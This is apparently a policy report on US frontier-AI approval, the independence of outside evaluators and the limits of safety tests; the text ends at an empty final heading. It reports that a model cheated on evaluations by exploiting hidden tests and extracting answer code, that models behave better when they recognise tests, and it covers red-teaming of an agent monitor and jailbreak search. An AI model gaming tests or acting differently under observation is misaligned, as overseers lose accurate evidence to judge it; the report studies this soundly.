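Some observers concluded that the United States had accidentally created a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", Roytburg and Nolan reported.

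This description fits two companies in June and July. Anthropic could not restore its models without Lutnick's consent, and OpenAI waited for approval before selling Sol to the public. These cases don't show that every frontier release needs approval, and neither involved Google, Meta or xAI. Neither method could reach Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called that model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. By the autumn, official policy had moved toward letting companies police themselves.

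Yet Commerce never gave up the power it had claimed. No rule requires a lab with a strong cyber model to consult the government before launch, but the lab has reason to, because it can't know which finding might trigger another letter. Some of the effect of a gate may therefore have remained after the two reviews ended.

### From a planned regulator to self-policing

The labs' complaints about these reviews helped produce a plan for a more regular process. In July, Eastland and Cook reported that Bessent had helped design a regulator modelled on FINRA, which would vet models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The AI companies would help set the standards, along with Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

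Officials later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The White House accord followed two weeks later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and create a committee to oversee the work. The accord gave the government no role in any release, whereas in June the government had told companies which customers could have a model.

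On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists other leaders, all of them also administration officials. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the force reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do.

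Clayton seems unlikely to recommend a gate. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he has said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, and the force's charter warns against overregulation. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. But the FINRA idea may return in another form. Clayton may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

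On 3 December the force and the six signatories set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December, each company must have its internal team and outside auditor in place and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt "minimum internal standards for internal controls", in the words of a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The oversight committee should meet by the same date, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

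A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has finished writing its own standards for the auditor to check. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the new dates also carry no penalties.

### Independence from the labs and from the government

Being able to evaluate models without the labs' help protects an evaluation body from the labs but not from politicians. An evaluator could own its tests and computers, pay its staff from a compulsory levy, and still clear a model because the president wanted it cleared.

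The June order gives a role to the NSA, which probably needs the labs less than any other evaluator discussed so far, because it has its own experts and could keep its tests secret from them. But the NSA answers to the president, so needing the labs less doesn't make it politically independent. The secrecy that stops labs from training on its tests would also stop outsiders from telling whether a verdict was technical or political.

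The Fable 5 order raised this suspicion. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. No published evidence proves the speculation, but the government could not easily disprove it because it had published neither the order nor its reasons.

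OpenAI's case involved a different conflict of interest. When Sol went on general sale, Altman confirmed that talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI were continuing. A government that owned part of a lab would profit from approving that lab's models and perhaps from delaying its rivals'.

The accord has the opposite weakness. It keeps officials out of release decisions but lets each lab choose its own auditor. A badly designed body could have both weaknesses. In May, Hatheway (2026) warned in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* against a review staffed by intelligence officials and shaped by the companies under review.

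### Gadinis's case for a private body

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that no federal agency can be independent enough to control market access. He reads the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. On that reading, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed department, the office with blocking power that Senator John Thune favours, and the Treasury's version of FINRA would all ultimately answer to an official whom the president could fire at will.

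Gadinis would build on the labs' current practice of publishing safety frameworks and letting some outsiders test their models. He thinks they lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check compliance with it.

His model is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973, and he writes that for a quarter of a century it was "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a board of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the standard-setting board, but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

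The usual reply is that a private body cannot compel anyone, and the history Gadinis recounts supports this. The accounting committee reformed because a government regulator withheld something the committee wanted, and its standards bind companies because governments require them. The Fable 5 episode also supports it. If Capacity's report is right, Anthropic turned down the US government's request to pause, then complied the same day with a legal order, which a private standards body could not have issued.

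Gadinis could answer that the state should enforce the standard without writing it. That would make it harder for a president to dictate what counts as safe, but he could still decline to enforce the standard against a lab he favoured. A court might help a company whose model the government had wrongly blocked, but it would be much harder to find someone with the right to sue over a model it had wrongly allowed. Political control is therefore likely to be harder to correct when it makes approval too lenient than when it makes approval too strict.

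A private body would also leave the export powers in place, so a president could still pull a model the body had cleared, but would have to go against a published verdict. In June there was no such verdict, and Anthropic had only its own tests to counter the government's undisclosed reasons.

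## How far do today's evaluators depend on the labs?

Outside evaluators depend on the labs most heavily for access, even when they are publicly funded. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI is a government body that had worked with Anthropic before. The decision caused concern in Whitehall, but British law gave AISI no right to insist on testing the model.

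Its American counterpart, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway points out that these agreements are all voluntary. Three policy experts, including the NSA's former chief AI officer, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

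### What outputs alone can show

The weakest form of access to a model is "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains what such an audit can miss. If 10,000 prompts fail to get a bomb recipe out of a model, the auditor knows that those prompts don't work, but knows much less about whether the next one will. An auditor with the model's weights can search for a jailbreak far more efficiently, by calculating which changes to a prompt push the model toward the prohibited answer. This auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, or study the internal computations behind an answer.

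Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see a company's training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Auditors don't have time to try everything, and they can use these records to decide where to look.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries less risk than stronger forms, and the paper counts it as an advantage that the results of black-box audits reflect how a system behaves in practice. That advantage now looks doubtful. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

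*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard, defining an audit as rigorous verification by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It argues that even the best current assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

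### What the contracts have allowed

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, publishes the terms of much of its work. In October 2025 it published a summary of its review of OpenAI's experiments on the open model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI ran the experiments before releasing the model, to see whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous. OpenAI's guidelines specified which recommendations were in scope, and METR had to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025).

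METR had more access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Through an API, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and read the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers (METR, 2026). This is better than seeing outputs alone but less than access to the weights. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published.

METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation, but only with an escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The terms barred the nonprofits from independently disclosing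 what OpenAI had redacted.

METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on strong working relationships with companies. This led it to offer participants a "silent exit" from the exercise and to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases, it also refrained from making an unflattering claim. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may make concessions before the lab asks for any, even if its contract guarantees its right to publish.

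### What the September pledges delivered

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised "employee-like access" to outside teams that could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories,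 and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Other evaluators get less than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An intermediate tier would let evaluators publish without approval but give them less access than METR has.

Even narrow categories of redaction can cover a lot of evidence. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but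 they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator working under the same terms could perhaps show the evidence to a judge in private, but it would struggle to explain to the public why it had cleared a model.

OpenAI's programme, which it set out on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which makes tools for analysing the inside of a model, will work mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports these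 terms and notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

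Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report. The ostensible reason, thezvi writes, was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make other employees more cautious with the new assessors.

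No law requires either company to continue. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce will expire, although OpenAI and Transluce plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027. Anthropic's promise is more generous but just as voluntary, so withdrawing it would mainly hurt the company's reputation.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. For comparison, the US budget for 2024 gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million, and the British government launched AISI's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million. Although these sums cover different periods, they suggest that an evaluator can raise substantial funds without charging labs or waiting for a legislature, but donors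 can still change their minds.

Commercial testers find it harder to stay independent. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

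Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it could arguably pass. But it might lose a valuable partner if it gave a harsh verdict. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture would probably fail that test.

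Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, even if it has no plans to sell, and rules about fees would not cover this conflict.

### Who does the work

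Evaluation teams are small. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

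Hiring more people is difficult. Hatheway says that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that universities cannot match the pay. The European Union still found 60 independent experts to appoint in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), though part-time advice would not replace a staff of full-time testers.

California's SB 53 was written on the assumption that the expertise will stay in the companies for now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that it leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues see it as a way to avoid both acting early, which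 could entrench bad policies, and acting late, which could leave the public exposed. But they conclude that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem to check the companies' claims.

The pool of experts is small, judging by the report's own contributors. By the time it came out, two of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to labs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. A third had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a fourth works for Transluce, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced the report. But a regulator recruiting from the same pool would have to decide how long someone must wait before judging a former employer, and long waits would make the pool even smaller.

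Secrecy rules further reduce evaluators' independence. METR's embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people who can check the team's reasoning. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve or reject individual assessors.

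### Who writes the tests and supplies the computers

Evaluators depend on the labs less for writing tests than for running them. METR has its own suite of software tasks. AISI writes tests and publishes Inspect, the open-source software it uses to run them. But a closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator may have to rely on the lab's promise not to look at the questions or train on them.

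Evaluators have the most freedom with open models, which no authority can recall once the weights are published. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023, and it did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers had published the weights.

Labs also influence how outsiders test. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations. Such advice is useful because an evaluator who sets up a model badly will underestimate its capabilities. But the evaluator may have no good way to tell whether the advice is complete.

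In some reviews, the company also writes the document that the evaluator examines. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report with access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore saw substantial internal evidence, but Anthropic had chosen the claims that METR was checking.

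METR's computing power comes from tokens (units of AI model use) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided. The Next Web reported that the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR's recent funding commitments are more than 170 times that amount, but money alone would not have made the investigation independent of OpenAI. The investigators analysed the attack with a model from the same family as one that took part in it, and they would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to send its confidential records to another company's model.

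An evaluator could avoid some of this by running models on its own machines, but it would need very good security. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside the intended boundaries of tests at two external partners. METR has reported two security incidents, including the theft of an API key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations authors warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

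### How the evaluators compare

The table gives approximate ratings of dependence. "High" means a lab can withhold or control most of what the evaluator needs, "medium" means the evaluator has some resources of its own but still needs a lab's help, and "low" means the evaluator can largely manage alone. A dash means no rating.

| Evaluator | Access | Money | People | Tests | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
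| **CAISI** | High: voluntary agreements | Low: public money | Medium: labs have supplied technical staff | – | Medium: Anthropic has promised an allocation |
| **AISI** | High: Anthropic refused it a model | Low: public money | – | Low: writes its own | – |
| **METR** | High: labs invite it | Low: no payment for assessments | Medium: own staff, but small teams | Medium: own tasks, but labs limit some reviews | High: labs provide tokens |
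| **Apollo Research** | High: four months, with approved contacts | – | Medium: own team of six | Medium: own methods within an agreed scope | High: OpenAI supplies it |
| **Transluce** | High: six weeks, selected models | – | – | Medium: studies OpenAI's tests | High: OpenAI supplies it |
| **Goodfire** | High: OpenAI grants it | – | – | Medium: own tools, used largely for OpenAI's purposes | – |
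| **Faculty (Accenture)** | High: Anthropic grants it | High: Anthropic pays | – | – | – |

### What a law could change

Only a law can end evaluators' dependence on the labs for access to closed models. It would have to cover internal records and conversations with employees as well as the models, because evaluators need these to decide what to test. It would also have to limit redactions and protect employees who talk to evaluators.

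The FRONTIER Act could make part of this compulsory. It would require labs to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, and the state must now certify verification organisations by January 2028, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405's registry comes with standards for auditors' independence. Such standards can exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, but they do not in themselves require labs to admit any auditor.

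Donations have already freed METR from relying on fees. A commercial auditor paid by the company it audits would need another source of funding, which would probably require a law, such as one imposing a compulsory levy. Building up staff and tests mostly takes time and money. Congress could fund 200 posts in one budget, but finding or training 200 people who know how a frontier evaluation goes wrong would take longer. An evaluator with enough money can buy its own computers, but it cannot run a closed model on them unless the developer agrees or is legally required to allow it.

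Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese labs test each other's models before release. This would supply expert staff and large computers almost at once. But each lab would depend on its competitors' verdicts, and a competitor could gain by delaying a rival's model or by testing it leniently in the hope of similar treatment.

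## Can current tests support a decision to pass or block a model?

An evaluator with its own money, staff and computers would still have to use existing tests, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Current tests can sometimes justify blocking a model, because an evaluator who watches a model break into a simulated network knows that it has the skill. They are much weaker grounds for passing one. A model that doesn't break in may lack the skill, but the evaluator may also have set the model up badly, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

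To support a pass-or-fail decision, a test needs a valid link to the harm, a threshold, a known error rate, and results that others can reproduce. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from the decision and working backwards. For example, a regulator might worry that AI could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The regulator would identify which skills those attackers would need from a model, then decide what level of skill is unacceptable. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where feasible, which would stop officials from changing it after they see the score.

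Few existing benchmarks could meet these demands. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which gave a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same review that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some dangers have hardly any public tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

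*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark that gives a single grade for people asking "Should I release this system?" But the grades are relative to the best systems available. If all the leading models shared a dangerous weakness, a new model with the same weakness could still get a good grade.

### From a biology score to a biological threat

By early 2025 AI models were outperforming biologists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models can help beginners do laboratory work.

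Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

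So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they later pooled the results from all tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial would not justify blocking a model if the law required evidence that the model helps beginners. It also would not justify a pass if the law instead required the developer to rule out a doubling of beginners' success. A test can't settle who should carry the burden of proof, so legislators have to decide.

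Test results also depend on the setting. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. Even if AI had a large effect in the laboratory, a regulator would not know from that how much more likely an outbreak had become. The regulator would also need a judgement like the one in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, where forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Any threshold based on that prediction would be informed guesswork, as the prediction itself is.

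Trials are also slow. This one took four people over a year, and companies launched four frontier models while it ran. The laboratory phase alone took almost twice the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would normally give the NSA. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks used for individual releases. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, because a trial might find a danger months after launch.

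### One model with several scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated repeatedly, in one task by putting exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another by extracting source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

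The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. If a law set the limit at 40 hours, Sol would pass by METR's standard method and fail by the other two.

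METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Its standard method makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a task under the rules, but a cyber evaluator would want to count a model's ability to find hidden files as a skill. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the lab supplied part of the evidence that METR used in place of its own measurement.

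A model's score can also vary with the harness, the software that connects the model to a task. GPT-6 Astra's September results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, show how large the difference can be, though ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra still scored 96.7% with that harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

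ARC Prize uses the score from the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other score to show what a model can do with its maker's tools. People soon mixed them up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness.

A gate for dangerous capabilities would probably need the higher kind of score, because attackers will use whatever set-up works best. The lab usually knows what that set-up is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains how the official harness had lowered Sol's scores. A lab wants to publicize such settings when its model is on a public leaderboard, but it would have a reason to keep quiet about them if a high score could block a release.

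### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can add features to real software projects. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark that had leaked into training data. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn the recommendation.

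OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which may be low because the reviewers did not look closely at the other 445 tasks.

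Some broken tasks make models look worse than they are, for example by rejecting working code that names something differently from the original. Others accept incomplete fixes. These errors don't simply cancel out. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have got at least ten percentage points from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied answers from the projects' histories.

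OpenAI could audit these tasks because they were public. If an evaluation body keeps its tests secret from developers, they can't find broken tasks, so the body would need someone else to check the tests. A lab whose model failed a secret test would question whether the test was sound.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic that found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. It also cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested.

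The paper gives a hypothetical example of how this could invalidate a clearance. A regulator accepts models that scheme against their users in no more than 10% of cases. A model schemes in 5% of tests and passes. But if recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model will scheme in 25% of cases in ordinary use. Running the same test another thousand times would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct this difference.

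A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the case for passing it more than the case for blocking it. If the model does something dangerous in a test, it is able to do it, whatever it suspected. Good behaviour may show only that the model behaves well when it suspects a test.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of its other episodes. But the paper found no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model's reasoning included the possibility that refusing might be correct, but the model still carried out the unsafe instruction.

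METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluation body that passed every model with no detected misbehaviour would reward developers for training models that hide it, even if they did so by accident.

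### The error rates of a gate

A gate can err by passing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on automated software checks, requires reporting both error rates, because a gate that rejects everything lets nothing dangerous through but is useless.

Suppose labs release 40 frontier models a year, 5% of which are dangerous, and the evaluation body blocks 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented.

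| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| **Safe models** | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| **Total** | 5.2 | 34.8 | 40 |

The gate reduces the number of dangerous releases from two a year to 0.6. Yet almost three-quarters of the models it stops are safe, because far more models are safe than dangerous. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a stop involves. The public might gladly accept 3.8 mistaken stops a year if each means another month of testing, but if a stop means a ban, labs will fight every one, and they will usually be right that the model is safe.

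Nobody knows how often current tests would pass a dangerous model or block a safe one. To measure this, an evaluator would need a set of models it already knew to be dangerous or safe. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a sample of 150 cases for one such measurement. At 40 releases a year, collecting that sample would take nearly four years, and only seven or eight of the models would be dangerous. If the tests missed two out of seven, their true miss rate could plausibly be anything from 4% to 71%. An evaluator could get more cases by building dangerous models on purpose, but these might be easier to catch than models that become dangerous by accident.

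Rushed reviews probably miss more problems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Still, Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Requiring models to pass even mediocre tests could stop some dangerous ones.

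### Why a second test may add little

A lab normally tests its own model first, so an evaluation body provides a second test. Suppose each misses 30% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both miss 0.09 + (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 25.8%, which is only slightly better than the 30% the lab would miss alone. With two dangerous models a year, one would get past both testers about every two years, compared with every five or six if their errors were independent.

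The 0.8 is invented, but shared tests would raise the correlation. If the lab's tests leave out a way of making a pathogen, the same tests will leave it out when the body runs them. A model that can recognise a test when the lab runs it can also recognise it when the body does. Repeating the lab's test could reveal that the lab had misreported a score, but not that the test had missed the danger. A body that relies on labs to help write its tests, as evaluators now partly do, could therefore reach much the same verdicts as the labs, even with excellent staff.

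Shared grading tools cause a similar problem. Evaluators often use AI models to grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 or so items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made them equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. If the errors of the lab and the body in the example had the same correlation, about 17% of dangerous models would get past both.

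Using graders from several companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company shared more errors, which suggests that a mixture would help. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different companies were about as correlated as graders from the same one. In its tests, the best mixture combined frontier models with open models.

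Making the body's tests more independent of the lab's also leads to more false alarms. If each wrongly stops 10% of safe models, and either can hold up a release, together they would stop 19% of safe models when their errors are independent, or about seven a year. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would stop 11.8%, or between four and five a year. Labs would therefore find an independent body more annoying than one that used their tests, even if both bodies were equally accurate.

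### Requiring evidence of safeguards

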